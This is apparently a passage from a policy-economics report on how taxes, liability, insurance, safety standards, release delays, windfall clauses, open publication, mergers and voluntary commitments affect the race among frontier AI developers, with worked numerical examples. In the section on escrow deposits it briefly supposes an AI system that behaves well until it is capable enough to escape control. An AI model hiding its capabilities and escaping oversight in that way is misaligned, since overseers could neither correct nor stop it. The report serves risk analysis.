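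Measurement is a problem for almost every version. Electricity is easy to meter, but Faivre and Cen note that it is much harder to separate what AI uses from a data centre's other uses. Tokens are also hard to measure. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asks how a tax authority would identify a single token. A developer can also pay less tax for the same work by changing how its model divides text into tokens.

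Developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less compute. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* warns that a tax on training compute would therefore bring in less and less money. A fixed cap would also restrict developers less each year, because the same amount of compute would produce more capable models. A regulator would have to keep tightening the cap to hold the pace of development constant.

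The Tax Policy Center also objects that slowing AI and raising revenue are conflicting aims. They conflict slightly in the five-developer example too. A tax of 6 per unit raises the most money, 90, and leaves the total pace at 15. The corrective rate of 8 raises 80 and reduces the pace to 10. A government that mainly wanted revenue would choose the lower rate, and the developers would move 50% faster than is best even for themselves.

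## Liability, safety standards and mandatory delays

Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens, safety standards require a minimum of safety work, and mandatory delays hold back a finished system for a set time. Taxes and caps instead target the pace of development or the use of compute.

### Paying for the harm to others

In the five-developer example, suppose a court charges each developer for the harm that its own pace adds for the other four. One more unit of pace then costs a developer 0.2X in harm to itself and 0.8X in damages, so the condition for its best pace becomes

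12 − x = 0.2X + 0.8X = X

With five equal developers, X = 5x, and the pace x is 2, the joint optimum. If outsiders can also sue, and their combined harm equals that of the five developers, the pace falls to about 1.09, the social optimum.

A tax of 8 per unit also produces a pace of 2, but to set it the regulator must know the harm and the revenue in advance. A court has to measure only the harm, after it has happened. If the harm is twice as large as the regulator thought, damages double, and developers who foresee this choose a pace of about 1.1. If the harm is as expected but developers earn 18 per unit of pace instead of 12, they choose 3. In each case this is the best common pace, which neither the tax nor the cap achieved.

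Who receives the damages has a small effect on the pace. If they go to the other developers as compensation, each developer receives more by moving faster, because harm rises more steeply at a higher total. The pace then settles at about 2.3.

Liability does not stop developers from competing to finish first. With the earlier prize of 100, developers who pay full damages run at 2.67 instead of 2. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is still 33% when each developer takes into account all the hazard its research adds. Ordinary damages could not reduce it even to 33%, because a catastrophe wipes out every developer's stake, leaving the one at fault with nothing to pay.

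### How much liability makes waiting pay

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calculates how large a private liability would have to be. In Tan's release game, each developer's loss in a catastrophe, D, drops out of the choice between leading and following. He adds a payment, L, that only the leader makes if its system proves unsafe. With π as the chance that the system is safe, V its value, I the cost of releasing, and nothing left for the follower, the payoffs are

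leader: πV − (1 − π)(D + L) − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

They are equal when

V = (I + (1 − π)L) / π

Below this value, a developer does better by following than by leading. The developers' combined payoff from a release is positive only if V exceeds (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π. The two thresholds are equal when L = 2D, which Tan calls the double liability rule.

In the earlier numerical example, where π is 60%, I is 10 and D is 200, a liability of 400 raises the value above which leading beats following from about 17 to about 283. Release also starts to benefit the two developers together at about 283. For a system worth 100, any liability above 125 is enough to make following the better choice.

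The usual rule would charge the leader only D, the harm to its rival, because the leader is expected to take its own loss into account. Tan has to double that charge because he assumes that the rival would release anyway, so the leader's own loss doesn't deter it from releasing. If the rival would wait, a liability of D is enough.

Tan's "social planner" adds up only the two developers' payoffs. If a catastrophe also caused outsiders a loss of 1,000, the same derivation would give a liability of 1,400 instead of 400. The rule prevents releases that lower the two developers' combined payoff, but it does not stop developers from releasing at a loss to themselves. At a liability of 400, a leader that counts the possible payment breaks even only when the system is worth about 417, but it prefers leading to following once the system is worth 283.

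### Collecting before the catastrophe

After an extreme catastrophe there may be no court to award damages, no one to collect them and no use for money. A developer that expects either to win or to perish with everyone else can therefore ignore any liability it would face only in the second case, however large.

Tan's answer is to have the developer put money into an escrow account or a catastrophe bond before release. An independent custodian would hold the money, and the developer would get it back once the system had proved safe. The developer would forfeit it by releasing the system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. This differs from Tan's formula, which charges the developer only if the system is unsafe.

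In the example, a certain loss of 160 deters as much as a 40% chance of losing 400. If money is worthless after a catastrophe, the developer cares about the deposit only in the 60% of cases where the system is safe, so the deposit has to be about 267. A deposit of that size still deters the developer, while a payment due after the catastrophe does not. But the deposit enforces a certificate, so it can prevent only the dangers that the certifier can detect.

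Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin, and he thinks the mechanism is most useful for severe but survivable accidents. He expects it to reduce the risk of extinction as well, because the same misalignment would cause both kinds of disaster and a developer cannot tell in advance which it faces. That is plausible for faults that show up in small accidents first, but less so for a system that behaves well until it is capable enough to escape control. He also accepts that a developer might consider total dominance worth losing the deposit.

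### Harm ten times a developer's assets

Limited assets weaken liability even when courts work perfectly. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the harm it may cause.

A hypothetical developer has $10 billion in assets and a system with a 10% chance of causing $100 billion of harm to others. It can halve that chance by spending $1 billion on safety, halve it again for another billion, and so on. With full liability, it would expect to pay $10 billion in damages if it spent nothing on safety. The first halving saves it $5 billion, the second $2.5 billion and the third $1.25 billion. A fourth would save only about $0.6 billion, less than it costs, so the developer stops at three, which leaves a 1.25% chance of disaster.

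But the developer can lose at most $10 billion, so with a 10% chance of disaster it expects to pay only $1 billion. The first halving of that chance would save it $500 million and cost $1 billion, so it spends nothing and the chance stays at 10%. Doubling or tripling the damages would not change this, because the developer still could not lose more than $10 billion.

| Most that the developer can lose | Spending on safety | Chance of disaster |
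|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | None | 10% |
| $30 billion | $1 billion | 5% |
| $50 billion | $2 billion | 2.5% |
| $100 billion | $3 billion | 1.25% |

A company may have more to lose from bankruptcy than its balance sheet shows. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a December 2025 study by Cristian Trout, points out that the standard account of judgment-proof companies ignores future profits and everything else that owners value. If bankruptcy would also cost the developer's owners $90 billion in future profits, the developer would take as much care as one that could pay in full. This incentive is weaker for a developer that is losing the race, because it has few future profits to protect, and such a developer may pose the greatest danger.

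Using figures from mid-2025, Trout asked which developers could pay a sudden liability of $20 billion. He judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, and that smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere plausibly could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might if investors supplied more money, and both have grown a great deal since. He chose $20 billion because it is about the most insurance that any company can buy commercially, so we can't infer from his estimates who could pay for a much larger disaster.

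Liability can also fail because of the legal standard. Under strict liability, a developer pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Trout notes that courts tend to judge reasonable care by comparing a company with the best practice in its industry. If every developer neglects the same precaution, courts may find none of them at fault.

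### What compulsory insurance can add

Compulsory insurance is one way to address a developer's limited assets, because it adds an insurer's money to the developer's own. In the example, $20 billion of cover on top of the developer's $10 billion would reduce the chance of disaster to 5%, provided that the insurer cut the premium when the developer took precautions. With a fixed premium, the developer would still have only its own $10 billion at stake and would spend nothing on precautions.

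Trout's argument relies more on the insurer's supervision than on this extra money. He doubts that the leaders of OpenAI or xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, though he offers this only as an intuition. An insurer can inspect a developer, refuse to cover it, or require particular safeguards as a condition of cover. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on some compulsory cover for US nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants regularly and bases premiums partly on what it finds.

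He expects little from a broad requirement to carry about $100 million of insurance. Insurers would compete for the business and exclude catastrophes where the law let them, while the largest companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries. He would instead require a few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against named catastrophic risks, including attacks with biological or nuclear weapons and the failure of critical infrastructure, and would bar them from buying it from their own subsidiaries.

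The market is unlikely to supply such policies unaided. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few of them to offer hundreds of millions of dollars of cover at 6% to 10% of the insured amount a year. At those rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, but he expects supply to run out well before that level of cover, somewhere above $500 million. He proposes that developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government could force insurers to provide the cover jointly.

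A single insurer for the whole industry would have more reason to pay for safety research, since no competing insurer could benefit from it for free. It could also impose the same conditions on every developer. Under a negligence standard, however, it would have a reason to keep the industry's safety practices weak, because higher standards would expose its customers to more claims. Trout therefore favours strict liability. If the insurer were a mutual, it would belong to the companies it supervised, which would share an interest in cheap cover as well as in avoiding a disaster.

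With $2 billion of cover, the developer and its insurer together could pay only $12 billion of the $100 billion loss in the example. That is too little to make even the first halving worthwhile, so any improvement would have to come from the insurer's conditions. The insurer's incentive is also limited, because it would pay only the first $2 billion of the loss.

It is also unclear whether insurers could judge the risk. Trout's review of past cases suggests that they cope fairly well with dangers they have recognised. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet US cyber insurers paid out only 32% of their premiums that year. Insurers did badly with dangers they had not considered, such as the attacks of September 11 and the long lockdowns of the COVID-19 pandemic. Trout argues that even crude premiums, based on a company's size and its products' uses, could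 discourage some risky activity, but would do less to reward careful developers. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject but did not fund the study.

He acknowledges that human extinction is uninsurable. He suggests that the government could act as insurer of last resort for risks the private market can't cover, and charge developers premiums in advance. These premiums would work like a corrective tax and have the same weakness, which is that the government would have to estimate the danger beforehand.

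### Why developers can offset a safety requirement

A safety standard can require an input, such as a minimum share of compute for safety research. Developers may respond by taking more risk elsewhere, which economists call offsetting behaviour.

Gan tests this by imposing different safety shares on all three developers, who still choose how much of the rest goes to capability research.

| Compute required for safety | Research share when racing | Probability of catastrophe when racing | Probability under a common rule on research |
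|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (baseline) | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

More safety research lowers the danger at every later stage, so a month of delay removes less of it. At the old speed, waiting another month no longer meets the 8.3% threshold that a racing developer requires. The developers therefore speed up, and the 25% requirement shortens the takeoff period from 18 months to about 16.

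Because the developers respond by speeding up, the requirement achieves about three-quarters of the reduction in risk it otherwise would. Five times as much safety compute makes knowledge build up about 1.6 times as fast in the model, because returns diminish. If the developers had stayed at 50% research, Gan's formulas would give a probability of catastrophe of about 46%. With the speed-up, it is 53.6%.

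The same thing happens when safety research becomes more productive. If each month of it yields 25% more knowledge and developers keep the same speed, the probability falls from 75% to 63%. But developers raise their research share to 61%, so the probability falls only to 66%. When productivity rises by more than 25%, their response cancels up to about a third of the improvement.

A common rule on research has a far larger effect than the safety requirement. With a safety share of only 5%, the research rule reduces the probability to 5.8%, and raising the share to 25% lowers it by less than two more percentage points. Gan applies this comparison to the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

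The 75% research share is the most that the 25% requirement allows, and it leaves no compute for customers. The developers can do without customers only because, in the model, they earn no revenue from them during the takeoff period. Real companies need that revenue, so they would probably speed up research less. A safety requirement might even slow research if the compute for safety had to come from research. The size of the offset is therefore much less certain than the reason for it.

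A standard can instead set a result, for instance by forbidding release until the chance of a catastrophe is below 1%. This kind of standard is harder to offset, because a developer that skimped on safety to finish sooner would fail the test. But it is also much harder for the regulator to apply, because the regulator has to measure a small probability of something that has never happened. And a test that applies only at release doesn't cover what a developer does with a system internally.

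### Waiting periods before release

A mandatory delay requires a developer to announce that a system is finished and then wait before releasing it. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) argues that such a delay can make released systems worse if developers are not allowed to improve a system while they wait, because they will announce it earlier, after less development, to keep the same release date.

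The paper deserves little weight. Qi is its only author and lists the University of Michigan as his affiliation. He posted it as a preprint in March 2026, without peer review, and marked it "Preliminary and incomplete." Its central claim about delays also doesn't follow from its payoff formula.

In the formula, a developer that announces at time a and releases after a delay Δ receives

exp(−r(a + Δ)) × (value of the system at time a) × (market share)

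The delay multiplies every possible payoff by the same factor, exp(−rΔ), so it doesn't change the best time to announce. The developer releases the same system, but later.

Qi's example confirms this. Without a delay, the first release comes at time 0.38, in the model's arbitrary units. He claims that a delay of 0.19 makes the announcement come earlier, at 0.19. But a developer would get a payoff of about 0.12 by announcing then, and about 0.21 by letting its rival go first and finishing its own system properly, so it has no reason to announce that early.

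Qi adds that a delay would improve systems if developers could keep working on them while they waited. The formula contradicts this too, because developers could then announce an unfinished system early and release it on the original date, so a short waiting period would have no effect. To gain time, a regulator would have to start the waiting period only when the developer submits a version it can no longer change, which Qi warns against.

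Developers could still rush to announce for reasons outside his formula. If customers sign contracts or investors commit money at the announcement, the developer benefits without waiting for the delay to end. Quality at release then matters less to the developer, so it may announce sooner. Nobody has yet measured how strong this effect would be for AI.

A mandatory delay reduces the risk from an unchanged system only if testers use the time to find dangers and can stop the release. Suppose a system has a 40% chance of being unsafe. The chance of a catastrophe stays at 40% if reviewers can only wait, but falls to 20% if they catch and block half of all unsafe systems.

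An equal wait for everyone also preserves the lead of whoever finishes first, so in Gan's contest each developer would gain as much from working faster as it would without the wait. During the wait, a developer could use its finished system to help build the next one, unless the rule also covered internal use.

### What current laws make costly

The main laws on frontier AI in late 2026 mostly regulate safety procedures and disclosure. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk." The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations falls into this category. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to large frontier developers.

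| Law | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

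None of the three limits research compute or the speed of development, and none ties its fines to the full harm a system does to others. Victims can still sue under ordinary liability law, within the limits described above. The EU's law comes closest to controlling release, because the European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, or about 11 days of sales, while a $1 million fine would equal about 26 minutes. The smaller fine may still be enough to make a company publish a document or report an incident, since doing so costs little. It would hardly deter a company that expected to gain a month's lead by breaking the rule.

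Developers that comply with these laws also keep most of the gain from speed. In the five-developer example, a fixed cost of compliance doesn't change a developer's best pace. Even if every developer broke the EU's rules and paid 3% of its revenue in fines each year, the pace would fall only from 6 to 5.82. The required tests may delay a particular release, but a developer can shorten that delay by hiring more testers.

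Reporting duties could also affect the race by helping developers learn sooner that a rival has sped up, which makes restraint easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Public reports on new models help a little, but they usually come out when the models do. California also requires large developers to give state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Those summaries could warn officials earlier, but they don't go to rivals, who would need to see a change of pace to respond to it.

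## Changing who gains from winning

Fines, safety standards and waiting periods don't change the size of the prize for coming first. Other policies shrink the prize, share it, or reduce the number of companies competing for it.

### Promising to give the windfall away

In 2020 the Future of Humanity Institute proposed a windfall clause, a binding promise by a company to donate a meaningful part of its profits if advanced AI makes those profits historically unprecedented. The original aim was to spread the benefits of AI. Bova and colleagues added the clause to the model by Armstrong and colleagues to see whether it would also make the race safer. In that model, the winner's safety level is the probability that its AI avoids disaster.

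Every developer promises to give away a share τ of the prize. As before, enmity, e, is how bad a rival's win is compared with a disaster. Donation enmity, d, measures in the same way how bad it is for a developer if the money goes to the chosen causes. At d = 0, a donation is worth as much to a developer as winning and keeping the money, and at d = 1 it is worth nothing. If there is no disaster, the payoffs are

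winner: (1 − τ) + τ(1 − d)

loser: (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d)

A developer values the donation equally whoever makes it, so the last term cancels when we subtract the payoff for losing from the payoff for winning. The advantage of winning is then only (1 − τ)e, so a promise to give away half the prize halves that advantage.

A follower therefore has less reason to cut corners to overtake, and the leader can afford more safety. With a lead of Δ, its safety level was Δ/e. It is now

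s = (Δ/e) × (1 − τd)/(1 − τ)

or full safety if this exceeds 1. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the chance of disaster was 50%. If both developers promise half the prize and d is 0.3, it falls to 15%. The leader's payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.72 and the follower's from 0.3 to 0.55, so both gain from the promise.

### When a developer gains by signing

Bova and colleagues consider a case with two developers, enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2. The developers decide whether to sign the clause before they know who is ahead. Without a clause, the average chance of disaster is 23% and each developer's expected payoff is 0.58. If both promise the whole prize, neither has a reason to cut corners, so there is no risk of disaster and each gets 1 − d. They gain by signing if d is below about 0.42.

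The next table applies the paper's formulas to one value of d on each side of that limit.

| Share of prize promised | Chance of disaster, d = 0.3 | Payoff, d = 0.3 | Chance of disaster, d = 0.6 | Payoff, d = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0.58 | 23% | 0.58 |
| 50% | 14% | 0.62 | 17% | 0.48 |
| 90% | 3% | 0.68 | 5% | 0.41 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.70 | 0% | 0.40 |

The promise makes the race safer in both cases, but developers would sign it voluntarily only in the first. The choice of causes therefore matters, and letting developers help choose them could make signing more attractive.

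Developers also have more reason to sign as the race becomes more dangerous. With five developers instead of two, the chance of disaster without a clause is 45%, and the limit on d rises to about 0.67. Developers would then sign even if they thought donating the prize was somewhat worse than letting a rival keep it.

A developer would still prefer to stay out while its rivals signed, so Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only if everyone signs. This removes the temptation to free-ride, but it also lets a single developer block the clause, and a larger industry is more likely to include one that does.

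### Whether the winner would pay

Bova and colleagues' formulas imply that a leader free to leave the clause in the middle of the race would often do so, although the paper argues that developers would have no incentive to leave once they knew their positions in the race. In the two-developer case with d = 0.3, a leader that has promised everything gets 0.70. Without the clause, it would get more than that whenever its lead was above 0.35, which happens in about 68% of races. The follower would want to keep the clause.

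A smaller promise made after capabilities are known avoids part of this problem. In the example with a lead of 0.2, promising 59% of the prize is just enough for full safety when d is 0.3. The leader then gets 0.82 and the follower 0.66, so both want to sign. A leader so far ahead that it would take full precautions anyway has no reason to sign, but its promise would not make the race safer.

The winner might also refuse to pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with transformative AI could become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Companies can change their promises about future profits long before anyone wins. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns, with the excess going to its non-profit parent, but removed the caps when it restructured in 2025.

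A government could impose a similar rule without anyone's agreement. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's policy proposals of June 2026 list basic income, sovereign wealth models and equity sharing as responses to unprecedented economic disruption. Whether such a scheme slows the race depends on who pays for it. In Gan's model, a flat tax on developers' final wealth leaves their speed unchanged, whereas a levy on only the winner's extra profits reduces the prize.

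*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes wide international shareholding in the companies that develop AGI. An investor who owned equal stakes in every developer would gain nothing from one winning at another's expense. Shared ownership would do less to slow development if each company's managers were still paid for beating the others.

All these measures change the contest incentive but not the hazard externality. In the Armstrong model, removing the prize removes all the danger. But in Gan's baseline, giving away the whole prize would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, compared with 6% under a common rule. If the donations were worth nothing to the developers, giving away two-thirds of the prize would lower the probability only to about 49%.

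### Publishing every finding at once

Gan shows that open publication would, in an ideal form, remove both forces. Every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, so all of them work from the same frontier and reach the end of the takeoff period together. Their progress depends on z, the average share of compute they spend on capability research. Each developer's payoff is

exp(−H(z)) × exp(−rT(z)) × (B + Π/N)

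This is the payoff from Gan's race, except that every developer has the same chance, 1/N, of winning the prize. Rivals receive every finding at the same time, so more research doesn't change that chance, and developers lose the incentive to do research to beat each other.

Suppose one of three developers does a little more research. The average rises by a third as much as it would if all three did the same, so both the time saved and the added hazard are a third as large. These thirds cancel when the developer compares them. It stops speeding up when

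V = r

where V is the hazard that a month of delay would remove and r is the monthly discount rate. This is the condition for the common rule.

Sharing the frontier removes the hazard externality because a developer can then arrive a month earlier only by bringing everyone else forward too, which adds the full V to the industry's hazard. With separate frontiers and a prize awarded by lottery, a developer could gain that month alone while adding only V/3.

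The condition fixes only the developers' average spending, which is 0.06% of compute in the baseline, so one developer could spend 0.18% and the other two nothing. As long as all progress is shared, the pace would be the same even if sharing made research more efficient, because developers would use less compute.

### What breaks the result

Delays in publication restore some of the incentive to race. In Gan's baseline race, three-quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months, so with a three-month lag a developer could keep its work from that period private until it had finished. Arriving three months before two evenly placed rivals would raise its chance of the prize from 33% to about 38.5%. The gain is modest, but the incentive to seek it would be strongest when speed was most dangerous.

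Private research causes a similar problem, because a developer can get ahead while giving up little if it uses everyone else's findings and withholds its best ones. Inspectors would have to look for findings that a company had not published, which is harder than checking that it had published something. Gan distinguishes open publication from monitoring how much compute developers use for safety. Such monitoring makes no findings public and does not change the contest between developers.

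Foreign rivals could also read the findings without publishing their own. A rival that added its private work to the published findings would have a good chance of finishing first. The publishing developers would no longer race one another, but they would all face a competitor with a strong incentive to hurry. Gan leaves this out of the model and notes that publication limited to domestic developers would also require limits on foreign access.

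Those limits might also help with misuse. Gan treats catastrophe as a result of misaligned AI, so the model leaves out the danger that criminals or terrorists would use published findings to build a system without safeguards. The risk of misuse depends most on the least careful user, and open publication could add thousands of users. Sharing findings only among the developers would still end the contest between them, and would reveal less to outsiders. But every company would need strong security, since a leak from one would expose the work of all.

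Open publication also reduces the reward for investing in research. In Gan's model, research affects timing and danger but costs developers no money. If it did cost money, each developer would free-ride on the others' findings and do less research than the group would like.

Too little capability research could be harmful even in Gan's model, where speed is dangerous, because the safe path also depends on years of further growth in compute and on safety research continuing throughout. Investors may not pay for this if no company can earn more than its rivals by inventing something. Governments could fund the work, but they would have to decide how much progress to pay for. Publishing only safety findings would avoid most of these difficulties, but developers would still compete as before.

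### Mergers

Mergers act on both forces because they leave fewer rivals to take the prize from and make the merged company bear the losses of all its parts. In Gan's model, merging all three developers would produce the same result as a common rule, because the remaining company would have nobody to beat and would bear all the hazard to the industry.

A partial merger reduces the risk less. With two developers, the probability of catastrophe in Gan's baseline is still 53%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that consolidation can improve welfare "in some environments". Consolidation can help because each firm puts a smaller share of its resources into speed when there are fewer firms. In the earlier fixed-pool example, going from three developers to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 20%.

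Partial mergers can also increase the risk. Under Polborn's rule that the most reckless developer determines the danger for everyone, merging ten companies into two would raise the chance of catastrophe from 6.4% to 12% in the example with a prize of 0.2.

### A cautious public developer

Adding a developer that cares more about safety than speed can reduce the risk, as in the government-sponsored project that UChicago Harris (2026) describes. Private competitors may then take more care, because they have less to gain from shortcuts when a rival is slow, and more to lose if their own dangerous victory replaces that rival's safe one.

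In the simple fixed-pool example, suppose a government takes over one of three equally well-resourced developers and puts 10% of that developer's resources into speed, whatever the others do. The two private developers then reduce the share of resources they put into speed from 25% to about 20%, and the overall chance of catastrophe falls from 25% to 19%.

If the government instead adds this developer to an industry of two, the benefit is much smaller. The private developers stay at about 20%, and the overall danger falls from 20% to 19%. If the public developer puts 15% into speed, the danger rises slightly above 20%, because the extra competition outweighs its greater caution. A public developer that put nothing into speed would never win, so it would change nothing. To reduce the danger, a public developer has to be safer than the others but capable enough to have a real chance of finishing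 first.

A public developer weakens private companies' incentive to race only if it displaces a more aggressive competitor or makes shortcuts less attractive. It does not make those companies take into account the harm they cause to others. The public developer may also become less cautious, because officials who fear losing to another country may face the same pressure as a company's managers.

### Prices and power

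A merger would raise prices for customers. In a simple textbook market, people would buy 100 units at a price of zero and one unit fewer for each extra dollar, and each unit costs $20 to supply. If three companies each decide how much to sell, the price is $40. If they merge into a monopoly, the price rises to $60, and customers' total benefit, after subtracting what they pay, falls from $1,800 to $800.

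None of the models above compares this loss with the reduction in risk. A joint research project might avoid much of the loss if its owners continued to sell separately, although competition authorities would have to watch for agreements on prices.

Concentrated power is a more serious objection. If the most capable systems gave their owner great military or political power, a single company might become too strong for the government to control. Government control of the project would not solve this, because the officials in charge could use the systems against their domestic opponents. Rival developers provide some protection, though they add to the danger of racing.

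A national merger could also intensify the race between countries. *Should there be just one western AGI project* argues that centralising development might make the United States less likely to pause at a crucial time, because beating China would be part of the reason for centralising. A single project would probably be harder to steal from, but it might also lead China to try harder. The essay concludes that the overall effect on the race between the two countries is unclear.

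### Whether restraint protects incumbents

Critics of restrictions on frontier AI often accuse leading companies of exaggerating the danger to keep newcomers out. The incentive to keep them out exists even in models where the danger is real. In Gan's baseline, each of four developers expects to end up with 1.75 times what it would keep without the prize, if all survive. With three developers, that rises to twice what it would keep. Excluding the fourth therefore raises what each of the others expects to own by about 14%, before counting any gain in safety.

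A company's support for licences or other barriers to entry is thus little guide to whether it believes its own warnings. Companies can also seek advantage by opposing rules. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant says that racing leads large AI providers to lobby more for deregulation or for standards they write themselves. One comment is weak evidence of how common this is. Still, supporting barriers and opposing rules could both help a company that is already ahead.

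The charge applies much more strongly to some policies in this section than to others. Mergers and limits on the number of developers deserve the most suspicion because they give the remaining companies a larger share of the market. A windfall clause and open publication take away part of what a leader could win, so a leading company that bound itself to either would give up something valuable. That would be better evidence of sincerity than calling for rules that mainly burden others.

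## Voluntary commitments and rules that bind every developer

A developer can slow down on its own, or promise to, without waiting for the law or the prize to change. The effect depends largely on how its rivals respond.

### One developer's restraint in Gan's model

In Gan's model, rivals react to one developer's restraint only because it improves their chances of winning the prize. The restraint also makes everyone safer, but a rival's own speed still lowers the chance of survival by the same proportion, so the added safety gives rivals no reason to change their pace.

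If a developer has a chance p of winning, the contest makes arriving a month earlier increase its expected payoff by a proportion of

κ × Πp(1 − p) / (B + Πp)

Here κ is the decisiveness of the contest, Π the prize, and B what the developer keeps without it. When one of several developers slows down, p rises for the others, which has two opposite effects. As p gets closer to one half, a head start moves the odds more, so speed is worth more. But the developer also expects to own more, so the same gain is a smaller proportion of the total. For a small slowdown, Gan shows that the second effect is stronger, and rivals slow down too, if

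Π/B > N(N − 2)

where N is the number of developers. The threshold is 0 for two developers, 3 for three, 8 for four and 15 for five. A single rival therefore always slows down, while in a larger industry the prize has to be many times what each developer keeps without it. Gan's baseline of three developers and a ratio of 3 is exactly at the threshold, so a small slowdown gets no response.

Gan also calculates what happens when one of the three slows down a lot. The payoffs in the table, in multiples of B, come from applying his formula to his results.

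| Research share of the restrained developer | Research share of each rival | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if all three used the restrained share | Payoff of the restrained developer | Payoff of each rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (racing) | 50% | 75% | 75% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 0.38 | 1.01 |

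One developer acting alone achieves 27% to 30% of what a common rule at the same research share would. In the bottom row, the probability would fall to 61% even if the rivals stayed at 50%, because one of the three sources of hazard almost disappears. The rivals' slowdown lowers it by only another four points. The developer that holds back loses about a fifth of its payoff, while each rival's payoff more than doubles, so each of the three would prefer that another developer hold back.

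Even a mild common rule does better than this. With the delay to the end of the takeoff period limited to 12 months, the best common research share is 7.7%, and the probability of catastrophe is 47%.

A promise alone would not keep the developers to a common share. If all three promised 0.06% and one spent 5% without the others ever noticing, its payoff would rise by about 70%, the others' payoffs would fall by half, and the probability of catastrophe would rise from 6% to 19%.

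### When a commitment makes rivals more careful

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about commitments by a single developer. They include commitment devices, which stop a company from going back on its word, among the policies that can improve welfare in some environments. According to the Harris School of Public Policy announcement, if one company can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down, and all of them may end up better off.

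This happens in the earlier fixed-pool example, in which only the winner's safety counts. Each of three developers puts 25% of its resources into speed and has an expected payoff of −0.50. If one commits to putting only 15% into speed, and the other two know it, they reduce their shares to about 21.5%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 25% to 20%. The committed developer's expected payoff rises to −0.44, and each rival's rises to −0.29. The rivals take more care for the same reason they would if they were competing with a cautious public developer.

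The commitment helps the cautious developer only if rivals believe it. If they don't, and stay at 25%, its payoff is −0.57, worse than if it had made no commitment. Rivals have good reason to doubt a promise that the developer can quietly withdraw, because once they have slowed down, it would do best by going back up to about 23%, for a payoff of −0.38.

This result differs from Gan's mainly because the two models combine risks differently. In Gan's model, each developer's hazard is added to the total whoever wins, so beating a careful rival doesn't replace a safe system with a dangerous one. Real cases probably lie between the two, and neither calculation includes the reputation a developer loses by breaking a promise.

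### Company policies before August 2026

Companies' behavior provides a rough check on these models. It fits racing if a company drops its restraint when a rival gets close, and pacing if a company starts to hold back before anything has gone wrong and rivals then match it. If a company would have held back even without any shared danger, for example to avoid lawsuits, a private motive is enough to explain its restraint.

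OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, its policy on dangerous capabilities, lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI promised to check first that any such change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to announce it. This reasoning resembles Polborn's model, in which a careful developer can loosen its restrictions to the level of its most reckless rival without adding to the danger. The clause is consistent with developers racing each other, although it could also discourage a rival that hoped to gain an advantage by weakening its safeguards.

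In December 2025, Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared an internal "code red" and moved resources from planned products into the race to catch up.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but the pledge no longer applies when it has no significant lead over competitors. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, argued that stopping would not help anyone if rivals carried on. That claim is too strong in Gan's model, where one developer that almost stops lowers the probability of catastrophe by 18 percentage points. But doing so leaves that developer worse off, which is a reason to expect few volunteers.

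The new policy also differs from the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh describe, in which two developers that are level on the safety threshold hold back together. The change is consistent with racing, because if two level developers both followed Anthropic's rule, neither would have a lead and so neither would have to pause.

According to Tech Trenches' critical commentary *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic pledged in June 2026 to slow down if every rival did the same. This condition protects a company from being the only one to slow down, but it also means the pledge commits the company to little, because a single rival's refusal cancels it.

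The next month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing it. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Kaplan.

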